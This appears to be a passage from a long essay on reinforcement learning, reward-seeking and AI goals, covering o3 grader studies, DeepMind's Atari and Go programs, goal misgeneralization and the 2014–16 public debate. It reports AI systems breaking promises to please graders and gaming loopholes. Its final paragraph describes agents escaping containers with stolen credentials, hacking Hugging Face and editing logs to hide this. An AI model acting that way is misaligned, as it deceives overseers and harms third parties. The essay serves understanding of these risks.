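| Copy of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
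| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 87% is close to how often the later copy broke its promise before reading any of the documents. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behaviour. It sometimes wrote that its choice went against what its developers wanted, and made the choice anyway. The model understood what people wanted and did something else, which is what Yudkowsky feared in his smiley-face example.

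Hibbard could fairly cite the 9% as evidence for his claim that reward strongly influences a machine's conduct. A model that expects a reward for honesty is usually honest. But its honesty depends on its believing that somebody is grading it and on the grader rewarding the right thing. The people Hibbard's machine had to please would therefore have needed to be hard to fool for as long as it ran.

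Training that rewarded cheating on tests had a similar effect, raising gpt-oss-120b's average shift in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 points.

These results may not generalise, because the tests covered coding tasks and the o3 copies were not the version that OpenAI released. The method also cannot show whether a model pursues the grader's approval for its own sake or as a subgoal, for example to avoid being modified. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 4 December 2026) reported an attempt to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an open model whose makers published copies from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. Olmo may have had less of this training, or less varied training, than o3, or the trend may be specific to OpenAI's methods. One course project is not enough to establish which explanation is right, but it shows that reinforcement learning doesn't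 always produce a measurable reward-seeker.

### Paying the machine

For Rapaport, the promise test leaves some room for negotiation. Nobody can negotiate with a party that breaks its word 87% of the time, but the later copy usually kept its word when it expected a reward for doing so, much as people keep contracts more reliably when a court will enforce them. If a model mainly pursues approval from a grader, people have something to offer it that takes very little to provide.

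Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* develops this idea by proposing that developers satisfy an AI's unintended motives when doing so takes few resources, on condition that the AI behaves safely. The AI would then have less to gain from overpowering its developers and more reason to reveal its motives. The essay's leading candidate for such a motive is reward-seeking.

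Rapaport's proposal would fail if Arel's fourth step were true of the machine in question, because a machine that treats each reward as the new norm would keep needing larger ones. This step may therefore be the most important one for his proposal, even though it is the least important for his reply. Whether it holds depends on how a particular machine treats rewards it has come to expect.

The answer also depends on how far ahead the machine looks. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic reward-seeker as wanting high reward on the current episode, meaning the task it is doing now. Such a machine might cheat on that task but would have little reason to plan a takeover that would bring reward only years later. The essay also warns that similar motives may be at least as plausible and carry different risks.

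### Will more varied training make it worse?

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published by Teun van der Weij and colleagues on 3 December 2026, gives a mathematical account of why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. Some of its authors work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking.

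Simple arithmetic shows why this might happen. Suppose a model gets 10,000 rounds of training, spread evenly over ten kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind gets at most 1,000 rounds of practice, or at most ten if there are a thousand kinds. But the strategy "work out what the grader checks, and supply it" can get practice in all 10,000 rounds either way. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to a similar hypothesis. In that model, reward-seeking can start very rare and still dominate by the end if the training is varied enough.

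Doing what the user meant also works on nearly every task, so variety by itself does not favour a model that seeks reward over one that does what the user meant. The reward-seeking model outscores the other when the grader mistakenly rewards something the user would not want. Laboratories that broaden their training would therefore need their graders to stay accurate across all the new tasks, and accurate grading is hardest on the open-ended work that they would most like to add.

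### Machines that start without human text

Specification gaming readily applies to a machine that learns from scratch, such as the one David Silver's company hopes to build, because the boat that circled the lagoon had learned by trial and error. Language models do it too. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* tested them on four games with built-in loopholes, one of which allowed tampering with the reward, and found that they often learned to exploit the flaws without being told to. Machines can evidently learn this behaviour with or without training on human text.

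By the time o3 began reinforcement learning, it had been trained on text about tests, graders and people who cheat. AlphaZero observed only the board and pieces, not the process that awarded its +1. It could not form a belief about its grader, so it could not be a reward-seeker in the sense that Højmark and colleagues measured, however long it trained. A machine that started from nothing would first have to discover that something was scoring it. That seems possible in a rich enough environment, particularly if the machine can observe the scoring equipment, but the experiments on o3 are not evidence that it would happen.

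Researchers would also need a different test, because a machine that can't read would learn nothing from fake memos. They could move the reward and watch what the machine does, as Langosco and colleagues did with the coin, but they would first have to guess what else it might be pursuing.

Van der Weij and colleagues' prediction may extend further, because a strategy that works everywhere has the same advantage wherever it came from. An agent trained from scratch on one game would have little use for such a strategy, but one trained on thousands of different tasks might find it useful.

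The earlier reassurances apply least well to machines that learn from scratch. Hibbard relied on a human consensus about what counts as a person or as happiness, and language models absorb much of that consensus from text before anyone rewards them. A machine not trained on text would have to learn the consensus from its rewards and its dealings with people, so Yudkowsky's fifteen examples would apply again, roughly as he first gave them. Rapaport's proposal needs a common language, but a machine could become very capable at other things without ever having a reason to learn one.

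## DeepMind's Atari and Go programs: what learning from scratch meant, 2013–2017

When Arel and Rapaport's exchange appeared in 2012, the best-known program to learn by reinforcement was still a backgammon player from the early 1990s. In December 2013 DeepMind, then a small London company, posted a preprint about a program that learned to play seven Atari video games from the images on the screen. A second paper, published in *Nature* in February 2015, covered 49 games and helped set off a public argument about the dangers of AI. By October 2017 the company had a Go program, AlphaGo Zero, that learned without any human games and was stronger than the programs trained on them.

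Samuel had given his checkers program 38 board features to choose from, but DeepMind's programmers gave theirs none. This makes DeepMind's programs a better test of what a machine comes to pursue when people supply little more than a score.

### How the Atari agent learned

The programmers shrank the game screen to 84 by 84 grey pixels and gave the agent the last four images together, so it could tell which way a ball was moving. The agent chose among joystick movements, with or without the fire button, and its reward was the change in the score.

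A neural network took in the images and estimated the total reward that would follow each possible action. The agent usually took the action with the highest estimate and sometimes acted at random. After each action it corrected its estimate, much as the robot vacuum cleaner did, except that the programmers made later rewards count for less by multiplying them by a discount for each step of delay.

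Take Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Suppose the agent rates "move left" at 2.0, moves left, and gets a reward of 1 when the ball breaks a brick. In its new position, the best available action has an estimate of 3.0. With a discount of 0.9, the move now looks worth

1 + 0.9 × 3.0 = 3.7

The old estimate was 1.7 too low. With a step size of 0.1, the new one is

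2.0 + 0.1 × 1.7 = 2.17

A program that kept its estimates in a table would write down 2.17. But no table could hold every possible screen, so the Atari agent adjusted the connections in its network to bring the output closer to 3.7. This also changed the estimates for similar screens. The agent could therefore handle screens it had never seen, but learning about one screen could make its estimates for others worse.

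That was a serious problem, because consecutive screens are nearly identical. An agent that learns from them in order spends a long time on one kind of situation and may forget the rest. DeepMind's remedy was experience replay, in which the agent stored its most recent million frames, with the actions and rewards, and trained on random samples of them. According to Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, performance became much worse when the developers switched replay off. In one of their tests, the Breakout score fell from about 317 to 10. The developers also calculated targets such as the 3.7 from an older copy of the network, so that the target did not shift with every correction.

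### Forty-nine games

DeepMind used the same network design and settings for every game, but it trained a new copy for each. To compare games with different scoring systems, the researchers put the results on a common scale:

100 × (agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

The human was a professional games tester. If random play earns 100 points and the tester earns 1,100, an agent that earns 850 scores 75%.

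The agent reached at least 75% on 29 of the 49 games and beat the best earlier learning programs on 43. It scored about 1,300% in Breakout and 2,500% in Video Pinball, but only 13% in Ms. Pac-Man, 7% in Asteroids and 2% in Private Eye. It scored 0% in Montezuma's Revenge, no better than random play.

An agent of this kind lacks the knowledge that a person brings to a game. In Montezuma's Revenge, a person sees a key and guesses that it is worth having. The player has to climb down ladders, jump a gap and avoid a rolling skull before picking up the key, which earns the first points. An agent moving at random almost never gets that far, and without a reward, the correction rule has nothing to pass back to the earlier moves, however long the agent plays.

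The comparison with people also favoured the agent in practice time. The human tester had about two hours on each game, and the agent had the equivalent of 38 days, roughly 450 times as long.

### AlphaGo Zero as its own teacher

The AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol in 2016 had started by learning to predict the moves of human experts, and then improved by playing against itself. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, described a successor that left out the first stage. AlphaGo Zero had the same kind of network as AlphaZero, which followed two months later, and it trained in a loop:

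1. The program played 25,000 games against itself with the best network so far. Before each move it ran 1,600 simulations, which took about 0.4 seconds.
2. For every position it stored how often the search had tried each move, and who eventually won.
3. Training shifted the network's move probabilities toward the search's choices, and its predictions toward the actual results.
4. The new network played 400 games against the old one and replaced it if it won more than 55% of them.

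The search is what made this work. Each simulation followed a line of play from the current position, and at every step it chose the move with the highest sum of two numbers. One was the average result of earlier simulations through that move. The other was a bonus for moves that the network liked but the search had seldom tried:

bonus = c × P × √(all visits) / (1 + visits to this move)

Here *P* is the network's probability for the move and *c* is a constant that controls how widely the search explores. Suppose *c* is 1 and the search has run 100 simulations. Move A has an average result of 0.55, a probability of 0.5 and 80 visits, so its total is 0.55 + 0.06 = 0.61. Move B has a lower average, 0.50, and a lower probability, 0.2, but only 9 visits, so its total is 0.50 + 0.20 = 0.70. The next simulation tries B. If B turns out badly, its average falls and the search goes back to A.

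The search usually finds better moves than the network would pick alone. Training then teaches the network to pick those moves without searching, so the next search starts from better guesses. The first games were random, but even a random game ends with a winner under the scoring rules. The network could therefore learn to recognize winning positions near the end of a game first, and then earlier ones.

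After about three days and 4.9 million games of training, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version that had defeated Lee. It ran on a single machine with four specialised chips, while its opponent used 48. The researchers then trained a larger network for about 40 days, on 29 million games. It won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

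The score of 100–0 overstates what the program gained by ignoring human games, because the researchers had also improved the network. They estimated that using a better network design and merging two networks into one each added about 600 points on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. The match with Master is a fairer test because Master used the same network design, learning method and search, but had started from human games and used features that people had written.

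Another experiment by the researchers suggests why human games might hold a program back. They trained a network of the same design to predict expert moves. It predicted them better than the self-taught AlphaGo Zero did and played better at first, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours. The computer scientist Satinder Singh, quoted in Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017), concluded that reinforcement learning can produce far stronger programs than human expertise can. That conclusion was reasonable for Go, but it applies less to tasks for which nobody can write a perfect scoring rule.

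Silver and colleagues could also watch the order in which the program learned. After three hours it was capturing stones greedily, as human beginners do. By 19 hours it had the basics of territory and influence. It rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later dropped some of them for variations of its own. But it did not learn everything in the order people do. It was slow to understand ladders, a simple chase across the board that people learn in their first lessons.

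### What the designers supplied

DeepMind (2017) emphasised that the program started from completely random play. That is true of the network, but the designers had still made many decisions before the first move:

| | Atari agent | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rules of the game | none | exact copy, with the legal moves | exact copy, with the legal moves |
| What it observes | last four screens, in grey | grid of black and white stones, with recent history | grids for each kind of piece, with recent history |
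| Looking ahead | none | hand-written tree search | hand-written tree search |
| Symmetry | none | Go looks the same when rotated or reflected | not used |
| Reward | change in score, cut to −1, 0 or +1 | +1 for a win, −1 for a loss | +1, 0 or −1 |
| Other help | number of controls, and lives remaining | a formal scoring system and a limit of 722 moves | a limit on the length of games |

All three also had networks built to recognise a pattern wherever it appeared in the image. People chose the programs' settings too. An automatic procedure tuned AlphaGo Zero's search using a network from a trial run, and tuned it again before the 40-day run.

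Gary Marcus argued in January 2018 that such a list contradicted the phrase *tabula rasa*. He noted that most of the Go paper's 17 authors knew the game well, and that one of them, Fan Hui, had been European champion. DeepMind's researchers had chosen to build in symmetry for Go and leave it out for chess, where it would have done harm. The finished Go program was limited to one game on one size of board, and Marcus doubted that it could play on a larger board, or try to lose, without being retrained from scratch.

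His best argument compared the Atari agent with AlphaGo Zero. The Atari agent had fewer built-in parts, and he assumed it could not have reached the top level at Go. If so, some of AlphaGo Zero's strength must come from the parts the Atari agent lacked. He suspected that DeepMind had tried its Atari system on Go and kept quiet about the failure, but he had no evidence. AlphaGo Zero's ratings support his main point. With search, it had an Elo rating of 5,185. When it played the move its network rated highest, without searching, its rating was 3,055, slightly below that of the 2015 AlphaGo.

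DeepMind's defenders have two good replies. First, the rules of a game are not advice about how to play it. Someone who has only read the rules of Go will lose to any decent player, and the rules AlphaGo Zero was given don't include the fact that corners are valuable. Second, Silver and colleagues claimed superhuman play without human knowledge "beyond basic rules", and they published a list of what they had built in. On this reading, Marcus had refuted DeepMind's slogan but not its result.

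The second reply drew on later programs. AlphaZero dropped the symmetry trick and still won 60 of 100 games of Go against the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. Its successor, MuZero, learned its own model of each game. In *MuZero*, Stephen Downes took this as evidence that built-in rules can help but aren't essential. MuZero also used one method for board games and Atari games. Marcus had expected a program that covered both to need a broader set of built-in parts than the Go or Atari program had, but MuZero needed fewer in this respect. But it kept the tree search and the pattern-recognising network, and people still told it which moves were legal in the current position.

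The disagreement was about where to look for progress. In a 2017 debate with Marcus, Yann LeCun said that designers did not have to build any of ten basic ideas, such as objects, sets and causality, into a machine. Marcus replied by quoting LeCun's own early work, which said that good results usually require some built-in knowledge of the task. In 2019 Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in "The Bitter Lesson" that methods relying on human knowledge eventually lose to methods that rely on computing power. Within a week, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in "A Better Lesson" (2019) that human ingenuity was still involved, because people had moved it into the design of the networks.

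Marcus's criticism matters less to the question of control than it first seems to, because a hand-written search procedure can still find moves its designers did not think of. The designers could predict little about which plans the program would adopt from the method they had built in. The reward and the range of possible actions mattered more, and people controlled both in all three programs.

### What did these programs want?

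The goal given to AlphaGo Zero was to win. A win by half a point earned the same +1 reward as a win by fifty, so training did not favor larger margins. After 70 hours of training, one of its practice games ended in a half-point win.

The Atari agent's goal differed slightly from the score on the screen, because the programmers converted every reward to −1, 0 or +1. In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet is worth 10 points and a ghost at least 200, but the agent received 1 for either. The programmers did this so that the same settings would work on every game, knowing that the agent would be unable to tell large rewards from small ones. It was a harmless case of the difference between what people want and what they specify, which had worried Wiener.

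Both programs found subgoals. In Breakout, the agent learned to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall so that the ball got behind it and broke bricks from above. Early in training, AlphaGo Zero captured stones greedily, which looks like a subgoal pursued at the expense of winning. Training corrected this because grabbing stones at the wrong moment repeatedly lost games, and the program learned from the result of every game.

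But the finished programs may have pursued either winning or something that always went with winning on a normal board. DeepMind tested them on the games they had trained on, where the two goals would look the same. Telling the goals apart requires a situation in which they differ.

### The coin, revisited

Langosco and colleagues built such situations in their experiments with the agent that ran past the coin. They trained it to play the game CoinRun, using a standard method that also kept two sets of estimates. The actor, the part of the agent that chose the moves, learned from the predictions of another part, the critic, which estimated how much reward was coming.

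The actor and the critic had learned different things. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the wall at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference. To test whether the actor's goal was also to reach the wall, the researchers made the wall permeable. If it was, the actor should have stopped there, but in all 114 trials it ran straight through and kept going right. Langosco and colleagues described this as a substitute for a substitute. A researcher who inspected only the agent's predictions of reward would have drawn the wrong conclusion about where it was going.

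In another experiment, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When it was then given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Neither the agent nor a person looking at the training mazes could have told whether the goal was defined by colour or by shape.

Later work confirmed the basic result and made it easier to understand. Shah and colleagues repeated the coin experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that a small change in training could fix the problem. If the coin appeared anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training, the agent went on to collect it wherever the testers put it.

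A follow-up study, *CoinRun* (2023), shows that the score alone can easily mislead. Its standard agent picked up the coin in 59% of the test levels, but an agent that ignored the coin still bumped into it in 55.5% of them, because it was often on the way. The 3.5-point difference may only mean that the standard agent was better at staying alive. The researchers also built an agent that kept learning in the test levels without any reward there, and it would turn back for a coin it had missed.

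Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explained mathematically why rare exceptions in training may not be enough to teach a program the intended goal. For example, a mouse might be trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is in the top corner 999 times out of 1,000. A mouse that always runs to the corner earns 99.9% of the possible reward on average. If training stops once the average is within 0.2% of the maximum, this mouse passes, even though it will fail whenever the cheese is elsewhere.

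The researchers proposed having an opponent, which may be another program, choose the training mazes. It looks for mazes in which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result, a shortfall called regret. The corner-running mouse has an average regret of 0.001, but its regret in the unusual mazes is 1, so the opponent keeps choosing those until the mouse learns to look for cheese. The researchers proved that an agent that keeps its worst regret low must also do well by the intended goal under any mixture of the available mazes. In their experiments, existing methods of this kind did better than ordinary training but sometimes still produced the wrong goal.

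This is probably the most practical answer so far to the coin problem, though it works only if the trainers can create the revealing situations and the reward is right in them. Researchers can move cheese around a maze, but they can't easily stage a situation in which a powerful machine has a real chance to escape supervision. If the reward is wrong, searching for more of these situations would reinforce the mistake.

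*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that an agent trained where two goals call for the same behaviour may learn the wrong one. It also cites a result that an agent that copes well with many changes to its environment must have learned how that environment works. Together, these results support the argument, made against Hibbard, that competence corrects a machine's beliefs but not necessarily its goals.

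### The turn to human text, and the case against it

The field moved toward human data after AlphaGo Zero, even though that program had succeeded without it. Most leading models of late 2026 first learn to predict enormous amounts of human writing, and developers then improve them with reinforcement learning.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton observed that the game-playing programs worked in simulators with exact rules and a clear reward, but never carried over to open-ended problems in the real world. Programs that learned from human text became useful for far more things because that text covers nearly every subject. But Silver and Sutton argued that "something was lost in this transition" to learning from text, namely a program's ability to discover knowledge for itself.

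They gave three reasons not to rely on human data: the supply of good text is running out, existing data doesn't yet contain new theorems and inventions, and a machine that imitates human thinking inherits human errors. In their example, a machine trained on the thought of 5,000 years ago would have explained physical problems by spirits. To do better, it would have had to make predictions, run experiments and revise its conclusions.

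The same reasoning applies to rewards. Developers often train a language model using people who read its answers and rate them. Silver and Sutton called this prejudgment, because the person scores the advice before anyone has acted on it, and a rater who underestimates a good idea will train the model not to suggest it. They preferred "grounded" rewards that measure consequences. To score a cake recipe, for instance, someone would bake the cake and say whether it tasted good, rather than ask an expert to assess the recipe.

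Their own leading example, DeepMind's mathematics program AlphaProof, learned from both human data and experience. It started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs that people had written, then generated a hundred million more, about 99.9% of the total, by working with a system that checks proofs automatically. It performed at medal standard in the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Sutton went further that September. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, he said that language models are the wrong place to start, because they learn what a person would say and not what will happen. He also said that they have no real goals. Predicting the next word does not count, in his view, since the prediction does not change the world. Without a goal there is no right or wrong thing to do, and so nothing for experience to correct. (Sutton, who also argues that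 succession from humans to AI is inevitable, did not offer this as a warning.)

Patel asked why developers couldn't start with a language model and add experience afterwards. Sutton conceded that nothing prevents this in principle, but said that in practice it had always turned out badly because researchers get locked into relying on human knowledge. Patel replied that models that had won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad surely had the goal of solving the problems. Sutton agreed, but thought mathematics was a special case because its consequences follow by calculation, whereas a machine has to learn about the physical world by acting in it.

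Patel and Sutton also disagreed about how children learn. Patel thought that children learn a lot by imitation, and cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich on seal hunting in the Arctic, which is too complicated for anyone to work out alone. Sutton accepted the example but called such learning a thin layer on top of trial and error. He said that if we understood a squirrel, we would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

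Sutton was right that imitation alone does not give a machine a goal for what happens next. But his description fits the leading models less well after reinforcement learning. The o3 copies that broke a promise to satisfy their grader behaved as though they had a goal, though an unwelcome one. Language models also now write most of the code at the leading laboratories, and coding lets them run a program, see it fail and try again. Training models on text first and then on experience has worked better than he predicted, at least where the results are easy to check.

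### A company without pre-training

David Silver is betting that the other route will go further. His company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, which Kahn reported was Europe's largest seed investment to date. In June it chose Google Cloud to supply its computing, with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips (Ana-Maria Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). By September it had hired six people it calls cofounders. Three had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 program that played the video game StarCraft II at the level of top professionals.

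In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin of the venture firm Sequoia, an investor in the company, describe its planned system as a "superlearner". It is supposed to discover everything through its own experience, from basic movement to intellectual breakthroughs, with no pre-training. This standard is stricter than AlphaProof's and that of the 2025 essay, which allowed some human data.

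Kahn counts Ineffable among the "neolabs", young companies that all aim to build superintelligence, though their methods are less alike. The group also includes Safe Superintelligence, Recursive Superintelligence and several others.

The main technical obstacle is getting enough experience. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days, about 19 a second, which was possible only because a computer can play both sides and apply the rules exactly. If each attempt took an hour in the real world, one machine would need about 560 years to make that many. Simulators can help, but a machine may learn to exploit a simulator's errors. Building one rich enough to teach physics, biology and social life would also take a great deal of human knowledge, so Marcus could again object that the machine had not learned from scratch.

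### Does a human start make a machine's goals safer?

One argument for starting from human text is that a machine that already acts in broadly human ways needs less training by reward, and training by reward is what leads to specification gaming. A model trained on millions of descriptions of boat races will at least begin by heading for the finish. An agent that starts from random play has no such habits, so it doesn't favour one way of raising the score over another. Silver and Sutton hope that future agents will "discover strategies that might never occur to a human". In Go, such strategies included beautiful corner sequences. Wiener would have seen the same ability as the source of the danger, because people can't rule out a plan they haven't thought of.

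A machine that reasons in human language is also easier to supervise. Developers can read what a language model writes while it reasons, although the writing may leave things out. Silver and Sutton think it very unlikely that human language is the best medium for thought, and they expect machines to find more efficient ones. If they are right, people might be unable to read the reasoning of more capable machines.

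But human text contains our vices as well as our values. It describes fraud, revenge and the seizure of power, and a model can learn a good deal from it about tests and the people who mark them. A machine without that text would have to discover its grader on its own. That is an advantage, but it may not last, and when the machine made the discovery, it would have absorbed no reason to respect the people who judge it.

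Silver and Sutton proposed to address the problem of goals by letting users adjust the reward. If a user asked to get fitter, a second network would combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken into a reward, and the user's satisfaction would correct that network over time. They wrote that a small amount of human data could guide a large amount of learning this way and put right "any misalignment".

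This improves on a fixed score, but it closely resembles Hibbard's 2004 design and has the same weakness, because correction depends on users noticing the problem and reporting it honestly in time. A user might complain about a health assistant that raised their step count by making them anxious, but probably not about one that made them cheerfully dependent. Measured consequences can be gamed as well. Exam results, which they suggested as a reward for a language tutor, would go up if the tutor obtained the exam questions beforehand.

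*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) provides some indirect evidence. The researchers trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in small mazes, some with one goal and others with a first goal followed by a second. They then offered each agent pairs of objects, many of them new to it, and recorded which it reached first. The choices were surprisingly orderly. An agent that preferred one object to a second and the second to a third generally preferred the first to the third, and a simple ranking predicted the agent's more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs held back for testing.

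The agents tended to keep what they had learned first. An agent trained to find red crosses and then black rings still gave some weight to the features of the cross, although these no longer brought any reward. When the two goals shared a feature, such as the colour red, the second round of training strengthened the agent's preference for red and left it with a weaker preference for the new shape. Reversing the order of training could produce quite different preferences.

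If large models behave similarly, decent habits learned early from human text might survive later training by reward, particularly where the reward agrees with them. But bad habits would survive for the same reason, and learning to predict text is not the same as learning to pursue a red cross. Even simple agents differ. Brown and Young found that shape usually mattered more than colour, while the agent that Langosco and colleagues tested with the yellow gem went by colour. Nobody could safely predict from one set of mazes what an agent would value in the other, let alone what a language model would value.

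A direct test would compare the goals of two machines of similar ability, one that started from human text and one that did not, in situations like the one with the moved coin. DeepMind's researchers compared the playing strength of AlphaGo Zero and a network trained on expert games in a similar way. Comparing goals will have to wait until a machine trained without human data can do the same range of work as a language model, and by then the people running the test may be relying on the answer.

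## The public argument of 2014 to 2016

The dispute over learning machines reached the general public in little more than a year, and DeepMind was involved from the beginning. Google bought the company for a reported £400 million in January 2014, a few weeks after its first Atari results came out. Khatchadourian (2015) reported in *The Doomsday Invention*, a New Yorker profile of the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, that DeepMind sold on the conditions that Google never use DeepMind's work for espionage or defence and that an ethics board oversee the research as it got closer to general AI. Bell (2015) reported in *Will smart machines out-create us?* that Demis Hassabis, one of DeepMind's founders, later said Google's support for the ethics committee was part of the reason for selling.

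Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out the same year and became a best-seller. It opens with a fable about sparrows who want an owl to protect them, so they look for an owl's egg and put off learning how to tame an owl until they have one. Bostrom took up Good's idea of an intelligence explosion and argued that people's fate could come to depend on machines, as the fate of gorillas now depends on people. He worried that learning to control a superintelligent machine would take longer than building one. He also wrote that many of the book's points were probably wrong, though he didn't know which.

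Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, recommended the book on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". He had invested early in DeepMind to keep an eye on the field. In an online comment he put the risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" within five years, or ten at most, according to Player.One's *Google DeepMind Atari Demo Is Impressive But AI Doesn't Scare DARPA Roboticist*. Late in 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race".

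In January 2015 the physicist Max Tegmark brought AI researchers and people who feared AI to a closed meeting in Puerto Rico. Researchers had discussed the same fears in California a few years earlier, when, one organiser recalled, the general view was that "it's all academic". The Puerto Rico meeting led to an open letter, which Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, drafted and signed first. In mild terms, the signers recommended research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and added that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". Thousands of people signed. By the end of March, according to Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), about 300 research groups had applied for funding from Musk's donation for such work.

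### From Space Invaders to extinction

DeepMind's paper on 49 Atari games came out on 25 February, soon after these warnings. The Associated Press report, *HAL wins* (Borenstein, 2015), took its title from the murderous computer in the film *2001*. The Christian Science Monitor's *Artificial intelligence can learn Atari games from scratch, say scientists* (2015) opened by asking whether a robot uprising was coming, and answered that it might be, but only at the arcade. In *Google AI Learns Classic Arcade Games From Scratch*, Choi asked Hassabis whether it would be "Today, Ms. Pac-man; tomorrow, the world". Hassabis said no, agreeing with Musk that there were risks but adding that he thought any technology worth worrying about was "many many decades away".

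Most of these articles raised the menace as a joke and then dismissed it. The more serious mistake was to say that the program could apply its strategies to games it hadn't played before, as the Christian Science Monitor's reporter and a June 2015 newspaper report republished by Madan both did. DeepMind had in fact trained a new copy for each game, and Hassabis told Borenstein that the program was in some ways less smart than a toddler because it could not carry experience from one situation to another. That ability would have been a real step toward a general agent, so the error made the result look much closer to the machines Bostrom had in mind.

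The June report also said that the Atari breakthrough had "rekindled anxiety" about AI, and named Hawking and Musk among the worried. Both had given their warnings before the *Nature* paper appeared, though after the preprint on seven games. Musk did mention DeepMind, however, writing that people without direct exposure to groups like it had no idea how fast AI was improving. In December 2014, Gary Marcus played down Hawking's warning by saying that computers couldn't learn a new video game as a teenager can. Electronic Design's *Maybe it is time to fear the robots* (2014) cited DeepMind's Atari player in reply.

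Researchers also contributed to the mood. Russell told Quanta Magazine that if a newborn baby learned the games as quickly as the program had, "you would think it was possessed". He was commenting on the speed of progress, and he explained in the same interview that the program failed at games that required planning many steps ahead. By October 2015, a teacher of AI was complaining to Hawking that every class ended in "The Terminator Conversation" (Tegmark, 2015, *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*). The teacher thought the real danger was that AI, like any complex code that nobody fully understands, would behave unpredictably in unusual cases.

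AlphaGo's defeat of Lee Sedol in March 2016 prompted another round of alarmed coverage, which *Is the Fear of Intelligent Machines Justified?* (Gleiser, 2016) described as near-apocalyptic. Gleiser pointed out that Lee, whom one newspaper called the best human player in the world, was fifth in one ranking. Gleiser also noted that DeepMind's three founders had signed the open letter. Headlines that set prophets against sceptics tended to hide the fact that people building the machines were among those asking for more safety research.

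### Intelligence without ambition

In January 2015 the website Edge, which publishes essays by scientists, asked its contributors what they thought about machines that think. Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, gave the best-known argument against fearing them in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015). He defined intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and said that the goal comes from somewhere else. Some humans become despots, he argued, because natural selection shaped the brains of one species of primate that way. He said that people who expect clever robots to depose their masters are projecting an "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He found it telling that few prophets imagined AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate.

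This is a good answer to the films and to Wiener's comparison of machines with slaves, which assumed that a machine would have a slave's motive to rebel. But Bostrom already agreed with most of it. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) mocked the same mistake with an example borrowed from Yudkowsky, the old science-fiction magazines that showed giant insects carrying off women in torn dresses, as though a giant insect would find them attractive. Bostrom then stated a general principle, the orthogonality thesis, that almost any degree of intelligence can in theory go with almost any final goal.

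"Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the two axes of a graph. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. He allowed a few exceptions. A very simple machine might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent machine that urgently wanted to be unintelligent would not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom argued that even if there are moral truths that any fully rational being would obey, a machine could be extremely good at achieving its goals without responding to them. He was answering the objection that a truly intelligent machine would see that it is wrong to turn the world into paperclips, his example of a pointless goal. He used a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except that he doesn't care at all about what will happen to him on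 any future Tuesday. The man will accept agony on a Tuesday to avoid a mild ache on a Wednesday. Parfit called this irrational, and he may have been right, but the man could still be excellent at planning.

The orthogonality thesis is about what is possible, and Pinker could accept it, because if intelligence can go with any goal, it can go with a harmless one. To argue that there was a danger, Bostrom needed a second principle, the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some subgoals help with so many final goals that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue them. A machine whose only goal is to calculate more digits of pi will calculate more of them if it keeps running and its goal stays the same, so it needs no alpha-male psychology to resist being switched off. This is the best reply to Pinker, though LeCun and Russell were still arguing in 2019 about whether real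 machines would reason this way.

Pinker asked why an AI would want to disable its safeguards. An incident that OpenAI described in August 2026 suggests an answer. Suleyman (2026) reports in *A warning about 'model welfare'* that about 1,200 AI agents, each supposedly sealed in its own container, were assigned to get the highest possible score on a benchmark. They built a message board inside a software repository and exchanged more than 70,000 messages. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to get onto the internet and hack into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, looking for information that would help them succeed. They also edited their logs to hide what they had done.

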